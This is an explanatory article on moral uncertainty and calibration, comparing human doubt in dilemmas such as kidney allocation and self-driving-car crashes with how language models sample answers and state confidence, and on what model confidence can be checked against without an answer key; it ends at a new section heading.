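# Moral uncertainty in large language models: do they doubt as people do?

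## What do moral uncertainty and calibration mean?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that persists when someone knows all the relevant facts. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 80% confident in their answers, about 80% of those answers are correct. Catholic theologians were already writing about moral uncertainty in the sixteenth century, and calibration owes much to the study of weather forecasts. Both matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users ask them for moral advice and receive answers that vary in how confident they sound.

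### A dying parent asks for help

A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option sacrifices something morally important. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models hundreds of difficult moral choices. In one, your mother, who is terminally ill and in constant pain, asks you to help her end her life, and you can either assist or refuse.

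Suppose her son hesitates. He may be unsure whether a better drug would control the pain, whether she has weeks left or a year, and whether her wish is steady or will pass with a bout of depression. This is empirical uncertainty, and a good doctor could remove some of it. Now suppose he learns that she has six weeks left, that no drug will control the pain, and that her wish has held for months. He may still not know whether relieving her suffering matters more than the duty not to help end a life. That remaining doubt is moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the standard modern treatment, gives the example of Alice, who has £20. It would buy a restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she is unsure whether she may spend it on the meal because she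 does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

A group disagrees when its members give different answers to the same dilemma, however sure each of them is. For example, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, which covers a May 2026 poll, describes American views on doctor-assisted suicide as nearly evenly split. The Miami Herald reports the figures as 49% "acceptable" and 45% "wrong". The consensus level is the share of people who give the majority answer, so with two possible answers it runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). Here it is about 0.52 among those who chose one of the two.

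The size of a split also depends on the answers on offer. Leppert (2026), in *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 US adults with three options. Of these adults, 35% called it morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 34% called it morally acceptable, and 29% said that it was not a moral issue. Set "wrong" against "acceptable" and the country looks evenly split. Set "wrong" against both other answers and 63% stand on one side. (The two polls also differ in wording and date, so the comparison between them is loose.)

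Indecision means that a single respondent declines to choose, for example by ticking "undecided" or asking for a coin flip. In *Healthcare professionals’ attitudes towards euthanasia in the Balearic Islands*, between 14.6% and 30.7% of respondents marked "undecided", depending on the statement. Such an answer does not show whether the respondent doubts a moral principle or a fact. In *Exploring perspectives of Scottish medical students*, 7.5% were unsure or had no opinion on whether assisted dying should be legal for terminally ill adults, but 19.0% were unsure or had no opinion on whether a particular bill should become law as it stood. The question about the bill may have raised factual doubts, such as whether its safeguards would work, as well as doubts about the principle.

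A person can also be very unsure and still make a choice, as doctors often must. *Effects of Educative Materials on Doctors' Intention to Initiate Life-Saving Procedures* therefore measured choice and certainty separately. Participants considered the case of a 72-year-old cancer patient who wished to die, said whether they would accept that wish or start life-saving measures, and rated their certainty in that answer from 1 to 10.

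### Split groups without doubt, unanimous groups full of it

Suppose two groups of 100 people consider the mother's request. In the first, 50 people are certain that refusing is right and 50 are certain that assisting is right, so the consensus level is at its minimum even though nobody has any doubt. In the second, all 100 choose to refuse, so the consensus level is 1 even though each person puts the chance that refusing is right at only 55%.

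The average degree of belief that refusing is right is 50% in the split group and 55% in the unanimous one, so the averages barely distinguish the two groups. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask each person for both a choice and a level of confidence, and keep the two answers separate.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 54,827 judgments on 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose users decide whether the person telling the story is at fault. For each conflict, they calculated the size of the minority and the share of comments on each side that sounded certain, as rated by a language model. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded more certain. Near an even split, either side could sound more certain, so the headcount was a poor guide to how sure each side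 sounded. The ratings capture only tone, and people may write more confidently than they feel.

### Belief in degrees

MacAskill and colleagues describe a person as having a credence, or degree of belief, in each moral view. They sometimes write it as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), but they don't assume that people have exact credences, and they think everything they say would also work with imprecise ones. The son might give 0.6 to the view that a competent adult's wish to die settles the matter and 0.4 to the view that nobody may ever help to end a life. If he has no doubt about the facts, his confidence that assisting is right is 0.6. Their book is mainly about how people should act given such uncertainty.

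They also argue that nobody should be close to certain on contested moral questions. Ethics is hard, and a mistake in weighing one consideration can change the conclusion. Equally thoughtful and well-read people disagree, which is evidence that one's own reasoning may have gone wrong. Disagreement is still different from doubt, but if they are right, each member of the split group is making a mistake by not treating the 50 people on the other side as a reason for doubt.

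MacAskill and colleagues' last argument concerns overconfidence. Psychologists have found it almost everywhere they could check; subjects who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues expect the same in ethics, but they concede that nobody can test this directly by counting correct answers, because fundamental moral truths do not vary from one occasion to the next. They suggest an indirect sign instead. Someone who was 99% confident in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, but switched to a rival theory a year later was probably too confident.

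### Calibration, by way of the weather

Weather forecasters face no such difficulty, since by the evening everyone knows whether it rained. A forecaster is calibrated if, on the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure she uses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general condition, which in words reads:

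P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The bar means "given that". For the weather, a forecast counts as correct when rain comes.

Three forecasters cover the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The base-rate forecaster knows the local average and gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The careful forecaster gives 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days she gives 10%, and it rains on 6. The bold forecaster gives 80% on the same 40 days and 10% on the rest.

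Expected calibration error measures how far a forecaster departs from the condition above. One sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. The bold forecaster announced 80% on 40 days, when the actual frequency was 60%, and had no gap on the other 60 days. Her expected calibration error is therefore 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08, while the other two forecasters score zero.

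The Brier score is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination (AUROC) |
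|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Careful | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| Bold | 0.08 | 0.166 | 0.79 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. They lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates cases with one outcome from cases with the other. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn dry day, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the forecasts are no better than chance at ranking rainy days above dry ones, and 1 means perfect separation. The bold forecaster has the same discrimination as the careful one, because raising 60% to 80% doesn't change the order of the days.

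The Brier score reflects both qualities. It adds a penalty for miscalibration, subtracts a reward for separating the cases, and adds a constant that depends only on how often it rains. The bold forecaster scores 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.166. Although she exaggerates, her score is lower, and therefore better, than the base-rate forecaster's 0 − 0 + 0.210 = 0.210.

Calibration figures can mislead because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Lin and colleagues warn that expected calibration error changes with the number and type of bins, enough to change which method ranks best. Averaging over people raises a similar problem. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans to predict American football games in the 2023–24 season. On average, participants picked 60.6% of the winners and expected to have picked 58.7%. These averages are close because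 overconfident and underconfident people cancelled each other out; the typical individual's estimate was off by 15.7 percentage points. Over nine weeks of the same task, ChatGPT-3.5 was right on 66.4% of games, estimated 67.1%, and was off by 9.4 points in an average week. Nine weeks is a small sample and the model is now old, but the result shows that a chatbot's confidence can be reasonably accurate when answers can be checked against a known outcome. Moral cases such as the mother's request have no such outcome, so "correct" has to mean "meets some chosen standard", such as agreement with most people.

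### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

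A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model, given the mother's request, assigns "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "assist" 0.3. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "refuse" approaches 1. The same model can therefore look uncertain or decided depending on the temperature.

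The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict human-written text. If some writers defend assisted dying and others condemn it, a good predictor should give both continuations a fair probability, even if every writer was certain. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings of good answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant, which shifts the probabilities. Lin and colleagues cite early evidence that tuning on human ratings can make a model's reports of its own confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

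Sampling is one reason the same model can give different answers to the same question. An early draw affects everything after it, so an answer that happens to open with the mother's pain may lead to a different verdict from one that opens with the law. Another reason is the wording of the question. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions, and sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1. They then grouped answers that meant the same thing and counted how often each action came up. The result is a choice distribution, which is like a poll of many people but taken from one model.

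A model can split its choices evenly without being in doubt. If it always answers "refuse" under one wording and "assist" under another, its choices average out at 50:50, much like the split group's, though it never wavers under either wording. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict may also report low confidence when a user asks. It produces the words "I am 90% sure" token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the 90 to match how often the verdict would recur.

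Suppose a model answers "refuse" in 95 of 100 samples and states 90% confidence each time, on a question that divides the public almost evenly. Do the model's answers vary more across samples on questions where people disagree? Would it decline to choose if it could? Is its stated confidence of 90% calibrated against any defensible standard? Does that confidence at least discriminate, meaning that it is higher on easy moral questions than on hard ones?

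## How do people express doubt in moral dilemmas, and is their doubt well calibrated?

People show doubt about a moral dilemma when they ask for a coin flip, give a different answer when they see the same case again, take a long time to decide, or say they are unsure. Researchers have measured each of these, often with hypothetical patients who need the same kidney. Disagreement between people is easier to measure because it requires only one answer from each person, and one of the largest studies of it concerns self-driving cars.

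### Forty million decisions about self-driving cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors see a self-driving car that is about to crash. The car can stay on course or swerve, either path kills someone, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The accidents vary in nine ways: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, many or few, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or jaywalking, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

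Several of these features can change at once, so a simple count of decisions does not show how much each one matters. Awad and colleagues therefore estimated the average marginal component effect of each feature. This is the probability that people spare characters with the feature, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over all combinations of the other features. For age, the effect was 0.49. If every relevant accident sets young against old, the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives:

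P(young spared) − P(old spared) = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

People spared the young in about three decisions out of four. An effect of 0 would mean they spared each side equally often, and an effect of 1 would mean they always spared the same side.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the rest in descending order: sparing the law-abiding, people of high status, people of a healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and keeping the car on course. The last few were closest to an even split. Although sparing the young was the third strongest preference, about a quarter of decisions still favored the old.

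Awad and colleagues also looked at 492,921 visitors who had given their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics shifted an effect by as much as 0.1 or reversed one. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but the preference was stronger among women. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which differed in how strongly people held each preference.

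None of this shows how much doubt the visitors had. An effect of 0.49 could arise because three quarters of them always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, or because every visitor spares the young three times out of four. It could also arise because visitors follow a firm rule about something else, such as always saving the larger group and considering age only when the numbers are equal. They would then sometimes sacrifice the young without hesitation.

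Visitors also had to choose one side. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked Americans and Britons about one feature at a time, and let some of them answer that cars should treat both sides equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% said that cars should save women. Of those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Most of the people who chose women would probably have chosen equal treatment if they could.

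However, equal treatment is a moral position, and someone who picks it may be certain that sex should not count. People were also selective about when they chose it. In a second study, Bigman and Gray offered participants a car that ignored personal features when deciding whom to save. Most wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% still preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

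### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let people decline to choose. Participants in the first study saw 15 pairs of patients, each described by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and decided who should receive the only available kidney. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", while a group of 60 had to choose a patient.

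The group with the coin used it in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. How often they did so had little to do with how much the other group disagreed:

| Pair | Forced to choose | Consensus level | Coin flips when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 10 | 54 against 6 | 0.90 | 35 of 62 (56%) |
| Question 4 | 42 against 18 | 0.70 | 9 of 62 (15%) |

People agreed far more on question 10 than on question 4, but were also far more reluctant to decide. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that helps explain this. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. If people must choose, they overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin because they think one extra drink a week is too small a difference to decide who gets the kidney.

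Across all 15 questions, 16.6% of the forced answers went against the majority. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 17.3% for human answers to 14 pairs from the same line of research.

Many people who choose to flip a coin seem to lean toward one option, contrary to the common assumption that people flip only when the options seem equally good. When a coin was available, 62.5% of answers went to the majority patient and 29.6% to the coin. If the would-be coin flips had split evenly in the group that was forced to choose, the majority patient would have received 77.3% of that group's answers. The actual figure was 83.4%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the would-be coin flips must have gone to the majority patient.

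To find out why people choose to flip a coin, McElfresh and colleagues ran a second study in which 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients and could flip a coin instead of choosing. Twenty-six never used the coin. For the other 106, the researchers compared several mathematical explanations. Each assumes that a person scores every patient by weighing age, drinking and dependents, then flips a coin when the scores meet some condition involving a personal threshold.

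| Explanation | The person flips a coin when | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | the two scores are close together | 29 people |
| Both deserving | both scores are high | 22 people |
| Too different | the two scores are far apart | 11 people |
| Neither deserving | both scores are low | 8 people |
| Conflict | neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 people |

For the remaining 36 people, the best fit was a standard model of choice, random answering, or a small neural network that predicts choices without explaining them. These counts are rough, because the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers and the leading explanations were almost equally good at predicting the other 20. Still, the counts suggest that similarity is only one of several motives for the coin flips.

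People who flip a coin in a moral dilemma may not be morally uncertain. A participant who thinks that both patients deserve the kidney may be sure that chance is the fair way to choose. McElfresh and colleagues also suggest that some people flip a coin to avoid a difficult decision or the responsibility for it. Being forced to choose can be unpleasant. After a Dutch survey about priority for intensive care and vaccination, reported in *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, 49 respondents voiced concerns about the part that made them choose between people.

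### The same patients, ten times over

A person can also give a firm answer one day and the opposite answer the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three with an obvious answer and three without. The researchers switched the patients' positions and reordered their features at random to make these pairs harder to recognize.

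A person's stability on a pair of patients is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it runs from 50% to 100%. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, average stability was at least 99% on the obvious pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the hard ones. This means people departed from their usual answer to a hard pair about 12 to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18% for both experiments. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. Misclicks probably explain little of this, since a pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice.

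Because the same people saw each pair repeatedly, this experiment can separate disagreement between people from wavering within one person, which the Moral Machine cannot do. Answers to the most divisive pair split 53 to 47, but average stability on it was 86.4%. Someone who tossed a fair coin at each of 20 showings would score about 59%. The split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people with fairly steady opinions, and less from people changing their minds. This is much like the group of 50 people certain of one answer and 50 certain of the other.

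Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their response to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. People also change their answers in dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8 to 20% of participants reversed their answer about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

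Changing an answer is still an imperfect sign of doubt. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied in no systematic way. A participant's answers may be unstable because they reconsidered how much a patient's past crimes should matter, or because they were tired by the fortieth pair and had stopped reading.

### Slow answers and close calls

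Boerstler and colleagues found that, on each of the three hard pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice than when they stuck to it: 11.4 seconds on average against 10.0 on one pair, 13.7 against 9.1 on another, and 12.4 against 9.1 on the third. This is evidence against inattention as the main cause of changed answers, since inattentive people would be expected to change their answers when they rushed. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the smaller experiment, with 19 people, found no link between a person's average response time and the stability of their answers. Keswani and colleagues, with their larger sample, again found that slower responses went with less stable ones.

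Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's answers are less stable when the choice is close. From each person's choices, they estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score the two patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). The method itself may have produced some of this correlation, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs. Keswani and colleagues left repeated pairs out of their estimates and still found that answers were less stable on closer choices.

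People plausibly hesitate when the considerations are nearly balanced, and are then more likely to answer differently another day. If so, hesitation is some evidence of how firm a moral judgment is. It is much weaker evidence of how sure people feel, since participants in these experiments did not rate their confidence in each answer, and a person can think slowly and end up certain.

### When the doubt is about the facts

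Some hesitation that looks moral is doubt about what will happen. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a man off a bridge into its path. Researchers have usually assumed that readers believe these outcomes are certain. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Shou and Song that tested this assumption. Participants read two similar dilemmas. They estimated how likely the five were to survive and the one to die if they chose to kill, and how likely the five were to die and the one to survive if they did not.

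On average, participants estimated that the chance that killing one person would save the five, and the chance that the five would otherwise die, were both well below 100%. Participants were more inclined to kill the one person if they thought either outcome was likely.

A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a woman cares only about keeping the number of deaths as low as possible. If she takes the footbridge story at its word, she should push, because one death is better than five. But suppose she thinks that the man would certainly die while his body had only a 40% chance of stopping the trolley, and that without the push there is a 30% chance that all five would get clear. The expected number of deaths is then:

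- if she pushes, 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4
- if she does not push, 0.7 × 5 = 3.5

A participant who doubts that pushing someone to their death would save others may refuse to push for that reason alone. A researcher who assumes that she believed the story will then wrongly conclude that she puts a rule against killing above the number of lives saved.

In the 2020 follow-up, Shou and colleagues asked 84 people about 18 commonly used dilemmas. The probabilities people assigned to the outcomes were again associated with their moral choices, both in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge and in "impersonal" ones, where the harm is less direct. Since participants gave their estimates after choosing, some may have adjusted them to justify the choice. A second experiment is less open to that objection because the researchers changed the wording of the dilemmas. People were less willing to kill the one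 person when the text said the outcomes "will" happen than when it gave their probability as 100%, so many readers evidently take "will" to mean less than certain.

Participants in the kidney studies could also have been unsure about the outcomes. McElfresh and colleagues told participants that the operation is "almost always successful" and that patients who miss out are "likely to die within a year". A participant who flips a coin may be wondering about the exceptions. To isolate moral uncertainty, a researcher would need to state the outcomes as plainly as possible and then ask whether participants believed them.

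### Strong convictions and what shakes them

People can also have too little doubt. In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) review research on beliefs that people connect with their basic sense of right and wrong and regard as objectively true for everyone. They conclude that once people highly moralize an issue, they tend to become very confident in their view and unwilling to look for information that might correct it, whether or not they are right.

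Decety and colleagues try to explain this rigidity through metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking. People with poor metacognition are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which psychologists can measure only on questions with known answers. A link between moral conviction and poor metacognition would therefore show how people with strong convictions judge their accuracy on such questions. Applying that finding to their moral convictions requires a further inference, as does applying the general evidence of overconfidence that MacAskill and colleagues cite.

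Besides analyzing Reddit comments, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,159 adults each judged two of 135 Reddit conflicts and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Participants initially gave the highest rating in about 55% of the 4,318 judgments, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly divisive conflicts. In 105 of the 135, between 30% and 50% of Reddit users had taken the minority side.

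Participants then saw how divided Reddit users had been, how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither, and judged the case again. They saw no arguments. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant switched verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened, among those not already at the top |
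|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided people were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

When participants saw only how divided people were, those in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time, against 7.9% for those in the majority. One participant wrote that the near-even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way". So people do treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, as MacAskill and colleagues think they should, but participants did not weaken nearly three quarters of the judgments that put them in the minority.

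Other people's confidence also mattered. When participants saw both how many people took each side and how confident they were, those in the majority weakened their judgments 4.0% of the time if their own side sounded at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% if it sounded less certain. The opposing side's confidence had no clear effect of its own once participants could see the headcount. Chen and colleagues point out that support from confident allies may help a minority keep a sound judgment, or protect a mistaken one from correction. Their experiment cannot show whether anyone's revised judgment was better than the original.

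### Are people calibrated?

We can't say whether a language model is as well calibrated as people on moral questions without knowing how well calibrated people are. Measuring people's calibration requires a numerical confidence rating from each person and an outcome to compare it with. Without an answer key, the outcome could be the person's own later answer or the share of other people who agree. None of the experiments above makes either comparison in full. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues recorded people's later answers but no confidence ratings. Chen and colleagues have confidence ratings, but on a four-step scale without percentages.

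Their results provide a rough test of discrimination. After adjustment for other factors, participants with the highest initial confidence had 46% lower odds of weakening their judgment than those with the lowest, so confidence gives some indication of whether a judgment will hold. The test is rough because weakening includes a mere drop in confidence, participants made both judgments in the same sitting, and three of the four groups saw other people's views in between. It also doesn't measure calibration, since a group could be far too confident overall and still be more confident in the judgments that last.

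It is harder to judge whether people's confidence is well calibrated to agreement. A participant can be certain that the storyteller is at fault and still expect most people to disagree. Participants often gave the top rating to cases that divide the public, but this does not by itself show that they were overconfident. A proper test would ask each person to estimate how many others share their verdict, then compare that estimate with the actual number. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate this number the "false consensus effect". Someone prone to it could be badly calibrated about agreement and still judge accurately how firm their own opinion is.

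The two outcomes can also call for quite different confidence in the same answer. Take a participant who chooses patient A on 86% of occasions, close to the average for the hard kidney pairs. The chance that her answers on two randomly chosen occasions match is 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76, so she should say she is about 76% likely to give the same answer next week. If this is the pair that split participants 53 to 47, with A the more popular patient, she should put the chance that another person also chooses A at about 53%. Neither figure is her degree of belief that giving A the kidney is right.

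## What can moral confidence be checked against when there is no answer key?

Researchers can compare moral confidence with other people's answers, experts' judgments, or the respondent's own answers on other occasions. None of these comparisons shows how likely an answer is to be morally right, and the same level of confidence can look too high by one comparison and too low by another.

Suppose 100 people face a dilemma with options A and B, and 60 choose A. A language model answers the same dilemma 100 times and chooses A 98 times. It reports 80% confidence when asked. Researchers then reword the dilemma in ten ways, and the model chooses A in seven of the ten versions.

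| Standard for the 80% | Outcome in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | The model agrees with the majority | None from one dilemma |
| The share of people who agree | 60% | 20 points too high |
| Expert judgment | Unknown until a panel answers | None yet |
| The model's answer after rewording | Same answer 70% of the time | 10 points too high |
| The model's answer to the same wording | Same answer 98% of the time | 18 points too low |
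| A prediction of what people will say | The model made no prediction | None yet |
| Moral truth | Unknown, if there is one | None |

### The majority answer

The simplest standard counts an answer as correct if most people gave it. A single dilemma cannot show whether 80% is the right confidence by this standard. If the model and most people choose A, the model's answer counts as correct whether it stated 55%, 80% or 99%. A researcher would need, say, 50 dilemmas on which the model states 80% confidence, and would check whether it gives the majority answer on about 40 of them.

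Close votes are also unreliable as an answer key. If 60 of 100 people choose A, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so another sample might produce a different majority.

A larger problem appears when people disagree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical "oracle" whose confidence in each answer is the share of people who chose it. On the dilemma above, it would give A 60%. The oracle's top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% whenever anyone disagrees. It therefore scores as badly underconfident on expected calibration error.

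Baan and colleagues showed this on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. For example, given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people said that "The woman is sewing" was definitely correct, 34 said it was definitely incorrect, and 31 said neither. Because the oracle is always correct, its calibration error of 0.25 is 1 minus its average confidence, which must have been 0.75. RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers trained for the task, scored better, at 0.14, even though it gave the majority answer only 74% of the time.

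They then applied temperature scaling, which uses a single number to adjust all of a model's probabilities so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03. However, its average distance from the split in people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched that split almost exactly on fewer questions than before.

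Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse when annotators disagree. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset that included ambiguous items, which 70% of annotators would label one way and 30% another. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against the labels of randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label was the same for every ambiguous item, so the procedure rewarded confidence near 100% where only 70% of annotators would agree.

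Neither study used moral dilemmas, but the arithmetic applies to any question that divides people. Whether the oracle is underconfident depends on what its confidence refers to. If 60% means "60% of people would choose A", the oracle is perfect. If it means "there is a 60% chance that most people choose A", the oracle is underconfident, because it knows the vote and should say 100%. Baan and colleagues start from the assumption that a model should report the split. When a chatbot says "I'm 80% sure", users can't tell whether it means one of these or something else.

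### The share of people who agree

Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers, one question at a time. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares for each option. With two options, this equals the distributional gap, which is the difference between the shares choosing A. The model chose A in 98 of 100 answers and 60% of people chose A, so the gap is |0.98 − 0.60| = 0.38. If we instead use the model's stated confidence of 80% for A, the gap is 0.20.

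A second measure compares the entropy of the answers. With two options, entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 1 bit when answers split evenly. The people's answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits and the model's have 0.14, so the model's answers vary far less. The last measure is the share of questions on which the model ranks the options in the same order as people do. This question counts as a match because A comes first for both.

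*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) makes a smaller change to the usual score. It keeps the bins of expected calibration error, but compares each bin's average confidence with the average share of people who agree with the model, instead of the share of correct answers. The oracle then scores zero. But errors can still cancel within a bin. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on two dilemmas, and 50% of people agree with it on one and 90% on the other. The average agreement is 70%, so the model gets a perfect score despite being off by 20 points both times. The distributional gap counts both errors.

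Collecting 100 answers to every dilemma is expensive. The share of people who agree is also the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees, so one person's answer to each of many dilemmas can sometimes be enough. Tao and colleagues found that one annotation per item worked as well as the full distribution of answers for choosing a model's temperature. Such data can show a general tendency to overconfidence, but not how people split on a particular dilemma.

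Researchers also have to decide whose answers count. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's split is not universal and that a sample may hide subgroups. A 60 to 40 split in favor of A could combine a younger half that favors A by 90 to 10 with an older half that favors B by 70 to 30. A model that matched the total would match neither group. Even a perfect match would show only that the model's confidence tracks how popular each answer is.

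### Experts and hidden right answers

Giving everyone one vote also ignores the possibility that some people are better judges than others. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) estimated how reliably each of nearly 700 annotators identified moral values in text. The annotators, who often disagreed, had labeled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages according to whether they expressed values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

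Their model assumes that each text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has their own rates of missing a value that is present and reporting one that is absent. It estimates these error rates and the true labels together. The probability of a label is proportional to how common that label is, multiplied by each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true.

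Suppose a fifth of all texts express sanctity. A careful annotator notices it in 90% of the texts that express it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. Two less careful annotators notice it half the time and wrongly report it 10% of the time. The careful annotator says that a certain text expresses sanctity, and the other two say it doesn't:

- sanctity present: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
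- sanctity absent: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.032

The probability that the text expresses sanctity is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.032), or about 58%, although two of the three annotators said no. Researchers could compare a language model's confidence with that 58%.

The careless annotators in this example are close to the human average that Skorski and Landowska estimated. People missed 52.7% of the values present and wrongly reported 10.1% of those absent. The language models Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers treated as additional annotators, missed only 19.4% but wrongly reported 16.1%. Skorski and Landowska did not test whether the models' confidence in these answers was calibrated.

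Their method suits questions that have a right answer but that some annotators label carelessly or with bias. It is harder to justify for the dying mother's request in the first section, because two people may understand everything and still disagree, and the method would treat at least one of them as mistaken. It also estimates each annotator's reliability largely from their agreement with the others, starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. If nearly everyone shares the same moral error, it will tend to rate the few dissenters as unreliable.

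Moral confidence could instead be checked against expert judgment. Skorski and Landowska had an independent specialist review selected texts in which language models found much more moral content than people did, and the specialist sided with the models in most cases. But recognizing an appeal to loyalty is a different skill from knowing when loyalty should give way to honesty. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, points out that in real controversies we lack the track records that would show who is reliable, and that it is unclear what makes someone likely to be right about abortion. We could not choose a panel for its record of correct moral verdicts without already knowing some of the correct verdicts.

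### The model's other answers, and its predictions about people

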